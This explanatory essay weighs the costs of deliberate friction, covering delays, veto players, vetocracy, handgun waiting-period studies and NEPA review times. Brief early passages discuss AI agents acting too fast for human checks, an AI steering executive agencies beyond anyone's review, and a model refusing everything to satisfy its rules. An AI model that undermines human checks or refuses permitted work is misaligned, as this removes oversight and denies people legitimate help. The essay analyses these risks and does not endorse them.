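# The costs of deliberate friction: approval points, permitting delays and emergencies

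## What is deliberate friction, and what does it cost?

Deliberate friction is any step added to a process to slow an instruction before it takes effect. Examples include a bank holding a large transfer overnight, a city sending building plans to a committee, and a software team requiring a colleague's approval for any change to the live system. The delay is meant to give someone a chance to notice a mistake or an abuse in time to stop it, but it also holds up correct and urgent instructions. This old trade-off now matters for artificial intelligence because companies sell AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as running commands or sending payments, as well as giving answers. An agent can often carry out the instructions of its principal, the person or body it acts for, in seconds.

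The kinds of friction differ mainly in what happens if nobody responds. Under a fixed delay, the instruction takes effect after a set time unless someone cancels it, and nobody has to look at it. A right to object also lets the instruction go ahead by default, but it gives outsiders, such as the neighbors of a building site, the power to halt it. Under a review, nothing happens until an examiner reaches a decision, so an overworked examiner can hold up a good plan just by being slow. An extra signature also requires someone to act, though the second signer may need only a minute and often doesn't have to give reasons. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the word vetocracy for a system in which so many actors can block action that little gets done.

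### The argument from lost time

Until recently, most major orders had to pass through other people before they took effect. A minister's decision went to officials, then to clerks, then perhaps to a bank or a police station. Each handover took time and gave someone a chance to question, delay or refuse the order, so the slowness worked as a safeguard even though much of it was never intended as one.

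*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, makes one version of the argument. Illegitimate attempts to seize power have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and have failed when enough of them refused. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

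In a related argument about lawful government, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein told Goldsmith, another legal scholar, that AI developed in the next three to five years could massively increase the American president's control over the executive branch. DiNapoli (2026) quotes the argument's premise, that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional." No president can personally steer the countless small decisions that agencies make. According to an abstract from the Law and Technology Workshop, an AI that monitors the agencies and inserts the president's preferences could steer those decisions faster than any person could review them.

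Friction can be useful even when everyone means well. Suppose a finance director misreads a spreadsheet and orders a payment of $1 million to the wrong account. With human staff, the order might sit in a clerk's tray until the afternoon, which gives the director time to reread the spreadsheet and the clerk time to notice that the account is wrong. A fast, obedient agent sends the money before either can catch the mistake. Making the agent more obedient does not help, because the error is in the instruction. Training it to refuse bad orders helps only when it can recognize them, whereas a delay gives people a chance to catch errors that the agent misses. *When Human in the Loop Isn’t the Same as Human Control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an extreme case, a "flash war" that starts because automated recommendations come too fast for anyone to stop them. The essay relays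 Oktenli's "Strategic Latency" proposal, which is to build deliberate delays into such decisions.

The clerk who might have caught the finance director's mistake also held up every correct payment that week. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check on the executive, and that few would call human bureaucracy a model of efficiency. It is also a problem when an elected government cannot get its own policies carried out.

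### What a delay cannot do

The main objection to friction is a serious one. A fixed delay holds up good instructions as much as bad ones. If 999 instructions in 1,000 are fine, 999 people wait because of one mistake, and the delay may not catch it. A principal who is confidently wrong will often still be confidently wrong the next day, and someone planning a fraud can allow for the delay. Waiting helps only if something changes in the meantime, such as a temper cooling, a colleague noticing the problem, or new facts arriving. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until then its option value.

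A review is supposed to do better, because the examiner tries to sort good actions from bad ones. But examiners sometimes stop a good action (a *wrongful block*) or let a harmful one through (a *missed harm*). An examiner who becomes stricter without becoming more skilled will miss fewer harms but block more good actions.

Wrongful blocks are much harder to see than missed harms. A missed harm usually leaves a victim, a date and a signature on an approval form. When something is wrongly blocked, the people who would have gained from it may never learn that it was possible. An examiner who wants to avoid blame will quickly learn that blocking is the safer mistake. Research can also measure harms more than benefits. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), part of a long-running review of American gun laws, reports that the vast majority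 of studies measured violence such as suicide and homicide. Far fewer measured defensive or recreational gun use, partly because reliable data on them do not exist. AI developers face a similar problem. Refusing a request never breaks any of Claude's absolute prohibitions, so a model could comply with all of them by refusing everything. Anthropic therefore adds that overcaution "has its own serious costs".

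### A simple cost test

Both kinds of error can go into one inequality. A check pays if

p·d·H > (1−p)(c·t + f·B)

The left side is the average harm the check prevents per instruction, where p is the share of instructions that are harmful, d is the chance that the check catches a harmful one, and H is the damage that instruction would have done. The right side is the loss from delaying or wrongly blocking good instructions, which make up the remaining share, 1−p. Each good instruction waits t hours at a cost of c per hour and has a chance f of being wrongly blocked, which destroys a benefit B.

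Suppose that one instruction in 1,000 is harmful (p = 0.001), that the check catches half of those (d = 0.5), and that each would do $1 million of damage. The left side is 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500. Suppose also that the check causes a one-hour delay costing $100, and that it wrongly blocks one good instruction in 100, each worth $10,000. The right side is 0.999 × ($100 + $100), or about $200. The check is worth having because it saves an average of $500 per instruction and costs about $200.

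The check in this example passes comfortably, but it will not feel that way to the people who live with it. Out of every 1,000 instructions, it wrongly blocks about ten and catches, on average, 0.5 harmful ones, which is roughly 20 wrongful blocks for each harm it stops. Neither a count of blocked good actions, however high, nor a single dramatic rescue shows whether a check is good or bad.

If delay costs $10,000 an hour, as it might when a hospital's systems are down or a fire is spreading, the right side rises to about $10,090 and the check costs far more than it saves. Even if reviewers caught every harmful instruction, the left side would rise only to $1,000. With everything else the same, the check would break even at about two and a half minutes instead of an hour. The hour's wait would also be justified if a harmful instruction would do more than about $20 million of damage. So an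 emergency is not a sufficient reason to drop a check, though it greatly raises the stakes needed to justify one.

The inputs are hard to estimate. At the original prices, the check costs more than it saves once fewer than about one instruction in 2,500 is harmful, and few organizations know their own rate that precisely. The chance of catching a harmful instruction, d, also drops when reviewers who have seen many harmless requests begin to approve without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. A longer delay may raise d, but in the $100 example, a second hour is worth adding only if it raises d by about ten percentage points.

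For a plain delay, with no examiner, it is fair to doubt whether d is above zero at all.

### Handgun waiting periods

Some American states make handgun buyers wait, typically between two and seven days, before collecting the gun. The delay is meant to give anger or a suicidal impulse time to pass.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, collected every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of swings that affect the whole country at once. They also accounted for background checks separately, so that the estimate would reflect the delay and not the vetting that often comes with it.

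They found that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%, or about 36 deaths a year in an average state. Killings by other means did not rise significantly, so would-be killers did not seem to be switching weapons. They calculated that the 17 jurisdictions with waiting periods in 2014 (16 states and the District of Columbia) were avoiding about 750 gun homicides a year, and that extending the policy to the rest of the country would prevent about 910 more.

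But a state that chooses to adopt a waiting period may be changing in other ways, so Luca and colleagues also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998. Only 19 states had to introduce a new waiting period under the law, which makes it close to a natural experiment. The estimate was again 17%.

The agreement between the two figures is a little less impressive than it looks. The standard error on the main estimate implies a range from roughly 5% to 28%. The Brady figure depends on separating the effect of the wait from that of the background checks introduced with it. Without that step, the drop is about 10% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Luca and colleagues let each state follow its own long-term trend, the main homicide estimate shrank to about 12% but persisted. The effect on gun suicides was 7% to 11% in the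 main models but disappeared in the model with a full set of controls.

A RAND study, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), posed a more direct challenge. It estimated the effects of ten kinds of gun law together, using deaths up to 2019. For waiting periods and gun homicides, it found a rate ratio of 0.99, where 1.00 means no change, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.14. A 17% reduction would be 0.83, which lies outside that interval. The study put the probability that waiting periods reduce gun homicides at 53%. Its method favors small estimates because it starts by assuming that any one law probably changes deaths by less than about 20%, and it covers only the first five years after a law takes effect. But the researchers also chose their model by testing candidates on simulated data, and they controlled for more of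 the differences between states.

Other studies also suggest that the effect on homicide is smaller than 17%. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, found no significant change in homicides from purchase delays. Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, studied a six-month rush to buy guns that began in late 2012 and found homicide rates 3% lower in states with delays. The comparable figure from Luca and colleagues, for homicides of all kinds, is about 12%. Delays may well have only a modest effect on homicides, and possibly none.

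The evidence on suicide has held up better, even though it was the shakier half of the original paper. Edwards and colleagues found that delays cut gun suicides by 2% to 5%, with no significant rise in suicide by other means. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarizes Arnold and Priestley (2025), who put the reduction at about 5%. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state with no waiting period, as one would expect if people can avoid the delay by driving to another state. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) reports a larger drop, 12%, that grows with each added day of waiting. Oddly, it also reports that suicides *without* guns rose by 12.6% after states repealed their waiting periods, more than gun suicides did. The repeals are unlikely to have caused that. Schell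 and colleagues estimate a 2% reduction in gun suicides but cannot rule out a small increase. A reduction of a few percent seems the best guess. It makes sense that a plain delay would do more against suicide, which is often impulsive, than against planned murders.

Much less is known about the other side of the inequality, the harm done by wrongful blocks. Hadah and colleagues value the deaths avoided at $41 billion a year, but they subtract nothing for the buyers who wait. The wrongful block that matters most here is one that stops a person under threat from getting a gun they need now. Giffords' *Waiting Periods Policy Summary*, from a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, cites a study of nearly 1 million first-time buyers in California, where the wait is ten days. The study found no homicides among the buyers or the people they lived with during the wait. That is reassuring about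 the worst case, but it leaves out buyers who survived an attack and people who were put off by the wait and never tried to buy.

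## Why do extra approval points favor leaving things as they are?

Most large public decisions need the agreement of several people or bodies. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls each of them a veto player, meaning that the status quo cannot change unless they agree. A new law in Greece needs only the parliament's agreement, while one in the United States normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) explains how to use these players' preferences to work out whether a government can change its policies.

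### A worked example

Suppose a city is deciding how much to spend on flood defenses. Each veto player has an ideal point, the budget they like best, and prefers whichever of two budgets is closer to it. The mayor's ideal point is $2 million above the present budget. She prefers any increase of less than $4 million to the status quo, because the new budget would be less than $2 million from her ideal. The council's ideal point is $6 million above the present budget, so it prefers any increase of less than $12 million. The two can therefore agree on any increase of less than $4 million. Tsebelis calls this overlap the winset of the status quo.

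If the finance director also has a veto and his ideal is 4, he would accept anything between 0 and 8, which includes every change that the mayor and the council could already agree on. His veto makes no difference, and in Tsebelis's terms the other two have "absorbed" him. But if his ideal is −1, a cut of $1 million, he prefers only budgets between −2 and 0. Neither the mayor nor the council wants anything in that range, so no change can pass.

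An additional veto player can therefore block any change if they are on the other side of the status quo from the others, but may make no difference if they share the others' preferences. Agreement also depends on how bad the status quo is. If the flood budget had already fallen to −5, even the player at −1 would welcome any level up to 3, and all three could agree on an increase.

Who makes the proposal also matters. If the council can make the mayor a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will ask for just under $4 million, the most she will accept. If she makes the offer, she will propose her preferred $2 million. A veto protects its holder from changes they dislike but gives them little say over which acceptable change goes through. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) uses Romer and Rosenthal's classic 1978 model of this kind, in which a legislature makes a proposal and an executive can only accept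 or veto it.

Governments seem to behave roughly this way. Tsebelis counted significant labor laws in 16 European countries and found fewer of them where the veto players were further apart ideologically, even after allowing for how long each government lasted. Until the mid-1980s, any member government could in practice block a proposal in the European Union's Council of Ministers. In 1987 the members began deciding more questions by a qualified majority, and within five years they had taken up hundreds of measures and completed the single market. Some of that surge probably came from the same enthusiasm that led them to give up their vetoes.

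The American evidence fits the theory less well. David Mayhew found about as much significant legislation when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when control was split. Tsebelis replies that control is almost never really unified. Ending a filibuster, a senator's refusal to let debate close, takes 60 of the 100 votes, so major bills usually need support from both parties anyway. He may well be right, but a theory is hard to refute if its defenders can find another veto player whenever a prediction fails. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) lists identifying the relevant players and working out what they want among the main problems in this research.

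### When reviewers make mistakes

Tsebelis's players block change because they want different things, but people who want the same thing can also block it by mistake. Suppose ten reviewers each pass 95% of sound proposals, and their errors are independent. If all ten must approve, only about 60% of sound proposals survive (0.95^10), so the group rejects about 40% of them even though each reviewer alone would reject only 5%.

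They also stop bad proposals, of course. Suppose each reviewer is poor at spotting these and passes half of them.

| Rule | Sound proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 95% | 50% |
| Five reviewers, all must approve | 77% | 3.1% |
| Ten reviewers, all must approve | 60% | 0.1% |
| Ten reviewers, any eight must approve | 99% | 5.5% |

The first five reviewers stop nearly all the bad proposals that ten would stop. Adding the other five stops another 3% of the bad proposals but also blocks another 17% of the sound ones. Even without counting their time, the extra five are worth having only if the bad proposals, if approved, would do about six times as much total damage as the sound ones would do good.

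*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) showed that a committee of a given size faces the same trade-off as a single examiner. Requiring more approvals lets fewer harmful projects through but blocks more good ones. That can be worthwhile when the pool of projects is poor, but when nearly every project is good, any scrutiny at all does more harm than good. In the table, letting two of the ten reviewers dissent saves almost all the sound proposals, so most of the loss came from giving every reviewer a veto rather than from consulting ten people.

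This makes the finance director with an ideal of 4 seem less harmless. He wants nothing that the others would refuse, but requiring his approval adds another chance of a mistake and another point where the plan can be delayed.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers decide independently. Pressman and Wildavsky used similar arithmetic to argue that any federal program's success is surprising. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that their approval odds had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special kind of process. For instance, sponsors can often revise a rejected plan and try again. If each reviewer allows one second attempt, with the same 95% chance of success, about 97.5% of good proposals get past all ten, and the main drawback becomes delay. If all ten reviewers make the same mistakes, they reject no more good proposals than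 one reviewer would, but they also catch no more bad ones.

### Vetocracy

In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013), Fukuyama argues that America's checks and balances turned into a vetocracy once its two main parties became polarized and about equally popular. In Britain, the government writes the budget and the House of Commons accepts or rejects it in one vote, usually within a week or two. The American budget spends months in committees, where individual members trade their support for favors and lobbyists can press their case at every stage.

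Fukuyama also blames the courts' large role in enforcing the law. In the 1970s the Port of Oakland began planning to dredge its harbor for larger container ships. It needed approval from several federal agencies and their state counterparts, and opponents sued over one plan after another for disposing of the toxic mud. The port did not get a final plan until 1994, at many times the original cost. Fukuyama thinks that people who distrust the government demand more legal checks, which make it perform worse and so increase the distrust.

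The journalist Ezra Klein uses the word "vetocracy" to explain why America builds so little. Astral Codex Ten's *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy* quotes an essay he wrote during the coronavirus pandemic in reply to the investor Marc Andreessen, who had called on Americans to start building again. Klein argued that Washington is full of plans for building things, but they fail because too many people can block them. He sees the same problem in state and local government and even in private companies.

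Klein and Derek Thompson developed the argument in their 2025 book *Abundance*. According to The Nation, they argue that liberal activists in the 1970s deliberately slowed government down so that people could see and stop abuses, and that incumbents and special interests later captured many of the new checks. The book's critics and admirers argue most about environmental review under laws such as NEPA and about neighbors' power to block new housing.

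### The case for vetoes

Michael Munger, reviewing a later book by Tsebelis for the Independent Institute, compares a political veto to an owner's right to turn down an offer for their property. An owner's refusal to sell is not a market breakdown. Munger thinks Americans are fortunate that their government cannot act easily, because a more responsive one would be more dangerous to liberty. He applies this even to the *liberum veto* of 17th-century Poland, which let a single noble end a session of parliament and void everything it had done. Most people now blame that veto for Poland's downfall, but Munger suggests there may be worse ways for a country to fall than through weak government.

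Vetoes also make a government's promises easier to believe, because a government with many veto players will find them harder to break. A company that builds a power station may need decades to recover the cost. If one party can rewrite the rules after every election, investors will demand a higher return or stay away. Tsebelis observes that economists tend to prize a government's ability to commit, while political scientists worry more about whether it can adapt to new conditions.

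Some checks have also stopped bad decisions quickly. *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy* (Mechanick, 2026), an essay for the newsletter Artificial Weights, gives several recent American examples. When the Trump administration tried to halt a wind farm that was already 80% complete, a court overruled it within a month. A judge also threw out the administration's attempt to block New York City's congestion charge. Both challenges relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets people challenge arbitrary government decisions that have harmed them.

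The claim that vetoes protect minorities is harder to assess, because it depends heavily on which minority holds the veto. Munger looks back fondly on John C. Calhoun's 19th-century proposal for "concurrent majorities", which would have let major interests block national decisions. Calhoun wanted it largely to protect slaveholders, a minority whose veto would have helped keep a far more vulnerable minority enslaved. By contrast, vetoes helped protect Black Americans when the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. Tsebelis argues that the Court could make such a large change because the American system has so many veto players that politicians were unlikely to overrule it. But the Court first had to bypass the vetoes that kept segregation in place.

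### Are vetoes neutral?

A veto looks neutral because its holder can block change in any direction. With players at −1, 2 and 6, the city can neither raise its flood budget nor cut it. Tsebelis argues that whether people should like this stability depends on whether they like the status quo, a point he says is often overlooked. He cites Daniel Treisman's study of 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s. It found that federal systems, which have more veto players, locked in low inflation in rich countries and high inflation in developing ones. Robert Franzese found a similar pattern in budget deficits, which stayed high in Italy and low in Switzerland.

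Vetoes protect good and bad policies alike, but they favor the people who gain from present arrangements over the people who lose. A policy can also get worse while it stays unchanged. For example, as prices rise, a minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less every year that lawmakers fail to agree on an increase.

The rules may also require many approvals to start a project but hardly any to stop it. Mechanick points out that Supreme Court decisions in the early 1990s largely exempted the president's own actions, and much discretionary spending, from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Trump administration pulled funds from two large New York transport projects and canceled Esmeralda 7, a solar project that could have powered nearly two million homes.

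The checks are themselves part of the status quo, and people who benefit from a check may be able to veto its repeal. Astral Codex Ten describes the result as a one-way ratchet, in which a scandal leads to a new veto point and hardly anyone dares remove an old one for fear of being blamed for the next disaster. Vetoes are sometimes removed, though. European governments agreed to give up many of theirs, and in 2017 a simple majority of US senators abolished the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees. The same essay also acknowledges that there is good reason for caution, because removing protections against abuse may lead to more abuse.

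### Who bothers to write proposals?

All of this takes the list of proposals as given. Hirsch and Shotts (2025), in *Veto Players and Policy Development*, ask how vetoes affect the people who write them. In their model, a proposal has a position on the line and also a quality, which covers things everyone values, such as lower costs or competent administration. Improving quality takes effort, but it can win over a veto player who dislikes the proposal's position. Each player's satisfaction is

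q − (x − y)²

where q is the proposal's quality, x is the player's ideal point and y is the proposal's position.

For the player at −1, the status quo, at 0 with no quality, gives a satisfaction of −1. A proposal at 1 with no quality gives −4, so the player vetoes it. If the proposer raises the quality to 3, the satisfaction rises to −1 and the player no longer has a reason to object. A player at −3 would require a quality of 7. A moderate at 0 would have accepted a quality of 1, but gets a much better policy because another player required more.

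Hirsch and Shotts imagine two rival groups that can each write proposals, which veto players can block. If the veto players are moderate, both groups may take part, but the vetoes weaken the competition between them. If the veto players are somewhat extreme, the group that likes the status quo mostly stops writing proposals, while its rival may work hard on a moderate, high-quality one. A centrist decision-maker can be better off with the vetoes than without them only in this middle case. If the veto players are very extreme, neither group writes a proposal and the status quo stays in place.

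Hirsch and Shotts think the US Senate has moved through these stages since the 1970s as the parties grew further apart. The pattern fits, though much else changed in the Senate over the same period. Their result also requires the person writing a proposal and the opposing veto player to agree on at least some of what makes it good, which may be hard when neighbors think any new apartment building will spoil their street. Still, the model shows that veto players can discourage people from writing proposals at all, a cost that a count of vetoed proposals would miss.

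### Replies to the abundance critique

Many critics of the book *Abundance* accept that some public projects take absurdly long. A skeptical guest post on Econbrowser, also titled *Abundance*, says California has spent about $14.4 billion over 17 years on high-speed rail and completed only 60 miles of track. The critics disagree with the book more about which obstacles matter and what should replace them.

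Revolving Door Project's *Fact Sheet Abundance Agenda* (2025) criticizes the movement for proposing the same remedy, removing veto points, in very different settings. Kenny Stancil, a researcher at the group, gives clean energy as an example in Common Dreams' *Detailed Report Exposes Serious Threat of the Neoliberal, Trump-Lite 'Abundance' Agenda*. He blames its slow growth less on environmental review than on investors who favor oil and gas and on private utilities that oppose new interstate power lines to protect their profits. If he is right, cutting back the reviews may achieve little. Under Tsebelis's theory, too, if two players at −1 are blocking the flood budget, removing one player's veto changes nothing.

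Mike Konczal argues that liberals turned to elaborate procedure in response to courts and conservatives hostile to public administration (in Revolving Door Project, *Key Quotations from Critical Reviews of Abundance*, 2025). If those courts are still hostile, they may more easily overturn the decisions of an agency that drops the procedures.

Rahman (2026), in *Participation and Power*, accepts that public participation can give well-organized groups too much power to block things, but argues that it can work without vetoes. When Oakland redeveloped its old Army Base in 2013, the developers agreed to labor standards and local investment. A board of labor, community and developer representatives then heard complaints while the project went ahead. This contrasts with the harbor dredging in the same city, though one project cannot show how well such boards work elsewhere.

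Mechanick would sort the checks by what they achieve. The extra studies and consultations that Congress has required since the 1960s are very burdensome, and Mechanick knows of only one case in Trump's second term in which they stopped an alleged abuse of power. They can also block protections for the public. The Federal Trade Commission spent more than five years on a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel, and a court then struck it down because the agency had not met an early analysis requirement. Mechanick would repeal most of these requirements, keep the right to challenge arbitrary decisions in court, and extend that right to presidential actions and discretionary spending. This seems better than cutting or keeping every check. But counting court victories leaves out any abuses that officials never attempted because they expected to get caught.

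## How much does environmental review delay American projects?

Critics of vetocracy often blame the National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, which since 1970 has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision before making it. The act does not give anyone a formal veto, and an agency may still approve a project that its own study shows to be harmful, as long as it has examined the harm properly and no other law forbids the project. NEPA also affects private companies that need federal permits, land or money.

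### How a review works

The agency first decides how much study a project needs. Most projects get a *categorical exclusion*, which takes days or weeks and is for kinds of action that rarely do significant harm. If the agency expects only minor effects, or doesn't know how large they will be, it writes an *environmental assessment*. A project likely to have significant effects needs an *environmental impact statement*, and most of the argument about delay is about these statements.

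An agency begins an impact statement with a public notice of intent. It then studies the project and its alternatives, often with several other agencies, usually publishes a draft for comment, and issues a final statement. The agency formally approves the project later, in a record of decision.

Opponents can then sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, most of them sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. The judge rules only on whether the agency studied the project adequately, not on whether the project is a good idea. A judge who finds a flaw can send the study back for more work. Until December 2026, the judge could also cancel the approval or halt construction in the meantime. Both the review and the lawsuit can therefore delay a project.

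### Testing the 4.5-year figure

*NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) analyzes about 32,000 federal reviews of energy projects. It was written for the Clean Air Task Force, a nonprofit that promotes low-carbon energy. Categorical exclusions made up 91% of the reviews. Among low-carbon projects, which here include power lines and nuclear plants, the median impact statement took 33 months from start to decision and the median assessment took 10 months. The median impact statement for solar projects took 21 months. Since mid-2023, the median impact statement for an energy project has been 212 pages long, not counting appendices.

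The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), from the White House office that oversees NEPA, covers every kind of project. It gives a median of 2.2 years for environmental impact statements finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. These times end at the final statement, and the formal decision typically comes about three months later.

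Environmental impact statements, the slowest kind of NEPA review and roughly 1% of the total, took an average of 3.8 years from 2021 to 2024, with a median of 2.5. People who want to change NEPA often say that a review takes 4.5 years, which is an older average for impact statements alone. It comes from the Council on Environmental Quality (2018), which measured the time from notice to decision for 1,161 statements finished between 2010 and 2017. Some very slow reviews pulled up that average. The median was 3.6 years, and a quarter of the statements took less than 2.2 years.

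The median, which the council argues is the better measure, is more useful to a developer who wants to know how long a statement will probably take, but the average better reflects the total delay. Of the 1,903 statements in the 2025 report, 542 took two years or less and 15 took between 13 and 14 years. Those 15 took about 200 years in total, as long as about 90 statements at the 2024 median.

Official review times also overstate the delay in some ways and understate it in others. They include time lost when a developer changes its plans or Congress holds up the money. But the count starts late. In *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* (Soraghan 2026), Alex Herrgott, who led the federal permitting council in Trump's first term, explains that companies used to spend months on studies that no law required before an agency would accept their application as complete and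 publish the notice. The averages also leave out reviews that agencies abandoned or have not yet finished, some of which may be the slowest.

### How often do opponents sue, and who wins?

Ruple and Race, in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, reviewed 1,499 federal court opinions and calculated that only one in 450 NEPA decisions went to court. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wants faster permitting, objects that this average includes huge numbers of routine actions that nobody would sue over. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, studied 355 major projects and found that 28% faced lawsuits before construction. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* found even higher rates among large renewable projects that completed a review between 2009 and 2023.

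| What the study counted | Share taken to court |
|---|---|
| All NEPA decisions, 2001–2013 | 0.2% |
| Major energy and transport projects, 2010–2018 | 28% |
| Solar projects with impact statements | 38% (12 of 32) |
| Wind projects with impact statements | 50% (8 of 16) |

These rates are compatible because opponents concentrate on the largest projects. The Breakthrough Institute, which favors reform, studied more than 1,400 court cases for *The Procedural Hangover*. It found that impact statements account for 1% of reviews but 37% of district court rulings. Environmental nonprofits took part in 75% of the judgments, and a single group appeared in 28% of the rulings on energy projects. The most frequent plaintiffs against solar and wind projects were local or regional environmental groups and tribes.

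Plaintiffs in NEPA lawsuits usually lose. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* reports that agencies won about 80% of appeals between 2013 and 2022. In the later and larger study, only 26% of rulings found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it. The institute concludes that NEPA has become a tool for obstruction. Eric Biber, a legal scholar, replies in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) that win rates reveal little about whether the suits had merit. For instance, an agency that knows its environmental review is weak may settle, so the cases that reach a ruling are not a representative sample. The threat of a lawsuit may also have made other projects better or worse, even when nobody sued.

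The median project in the Breakthrough study spent 19 months in court, and 7% of projects spent more than six years there. Biber suspects that these figures overstate the typical time, because cases that settle quickly often leave no published ruling. A lawsuit doesn't always delay a project, since developers can sometimes keep building. Four of the solar projects in the Resources for the Future study were producing power before the appeals courts ruled. Lawsuits helped to end three of the 24 renewable projects that opponents took to court and significantly delayed six. The projects that faced lawsuits took about as long to develop as those that didn't, but that comparison leaves out projects that developers abandoned.

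The Breakthrough Institute opens its study with the Smokey Project, a plan to reduce wildfire risk by thinning and burning parts of a California forest. An environmental group sued in 2013 on behalf of the threatened northern spotted owl. In 2017 a judge found the Forest Service's environmental study inadequate and stopped the project. The judge let it resume in March 2018 after the agency supplied more analysis, and the plaintiffs appealed and lost in 2019. In 2020, before the work had begun in earnest, the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site, including owl habitat.

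It is hard to know how much the lawsuit mattered. The project covered about 7,000 acres, less than 1% of the area that burned, and the judge had lifted the order more than two years before the fire.

### What else causes the delay?

Projects often wait after the environmental study is finished. Agencies have typically taken 2.8 months to issue a decision after the final statement, although the rules required a wait of only 30 days. At the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines, the gap between the staff's environmental documents and the final approval averaged 178 days under President Biden. Soraghan reports that it fell to 102 days in 2025. None of that 11-week reduction came from shortening the study, though the commission had been unusually slow under Biden.

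Financing, supply chains and local opposition also delay projects, as do understaffed agencies that coordinate poorly, according to Zapatka and Landau. Two of the solar projects challenged in court failed for reasons unrelated to the lawsuits. One developer gave up because the project was no longer economically viable, and the other could not get a permit from California's wildlife department. About 95% of America's solar capacity is on private land, where most projects never need a NEPA decision.

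The Center for Progressive Reform argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service report that found little data showing that NEPA plays a significant part. But a lack of data doesn't show that NEPA causes little delay, and Zapatka and Landau acknowledge that they have not tested whether it caused any particular delay. The causes are also hard to separate, because an agency that fears a lawsuit may study every conceivable effect, which takes longer if the agency is short of staff.

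Agencies can save time by reusing earlier work. When they had already studied a whole region or program, the median impact statement for a low-carbon project took 593 days instead of 1,087. The broader study itself took a median of 914 days, so two projects that reused it would together save about as much time as it took. These medians come from small samples, but agencies seem able to do this more often. Only 12% of the assessments and impact statements for low-carbon projects were either broader studies or reviews that built on one.

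### Do the reviews improve anything?

The benefits of review are harder to measure than the delays, because nobody can observe the project that an agency would have approved without one. In one of the clearest examples of a benefit, the Quechan Tribe won a court order in 2010 stopping the Imperial Valley solar project in California, and a new developer avoided the conflict by moving the project to nearby farmland. NEPA was only partly responsible, since the judge relied mainly on the government's duty to consult tribes under a separate historic preservation law.

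The Obama administration had fast-tracked the reviews of Imperial Valley and other renewable projects so that they could qualify for stimulus funding. Opponents sued over ten of the solar projects and three of the wind projects, complaining of inadequate studies and too little consultation with tribes. Resources for the Future found almost no new lawsuits after early 2014 against renewable projects approved by the Bureau of Land Management, which had handled those reviews. Developers may have learned to avoid sensitive sites and negotiate early, and opponents may have learned that they would probably lose.

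Environmental reviews can expose dangers to people as well as to wildlife. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, describes a case in which an appeals court found that a federal safety agency had not looked hard enough at how its liquefied natural gas rule would affect public safety.

Hurrying a review may cause delay in court instead. Ruple and Race found that opponents were less likely to challenge impact statements that agencies had spent longer preparing. This is only a correlation, and Bennon and Wilson suggest that one reason for it may be that developers who depend on private finance knowingly accept a greater risk of being sued to get a faster review.

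### From page limits to the Supreme Court

Congress first added general deadlines and page limits to NEPA in June 2023. Agencies must now finish an environmental impact statement within two years and keep it to 150 pages, or 300 for an exceptionally complex project. The limits for an environmental assessment are one year and 75 pages.

The page limits seem to have had a modest effect. Zapatka and Landau found that the average energy impact statement shrank from 317 pages to 269, but 35% of the statements still exceed even the higher limit. Appendices don't count toward the limits, so agencies may have moved some material there. The effect of the deadlines is less clear. The median time had already fallen to 2.5 years by 2021, two years before the law, and in January 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality thought it was too early to measure any further change.

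In 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and John Barrasso proposed a bill that would have given opponents of energy projects only 150 days to sue. It passed in committee but never got a vote in the full Senate.

The Supreme Court then changed the law before Congress did. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), it ruled unanimously that the review of a new railway for carrying oil did not have to cover the effects of drilling for the oil or refining it. The Court also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" and said that a flawed study is not always enough reason to cancel an approval.

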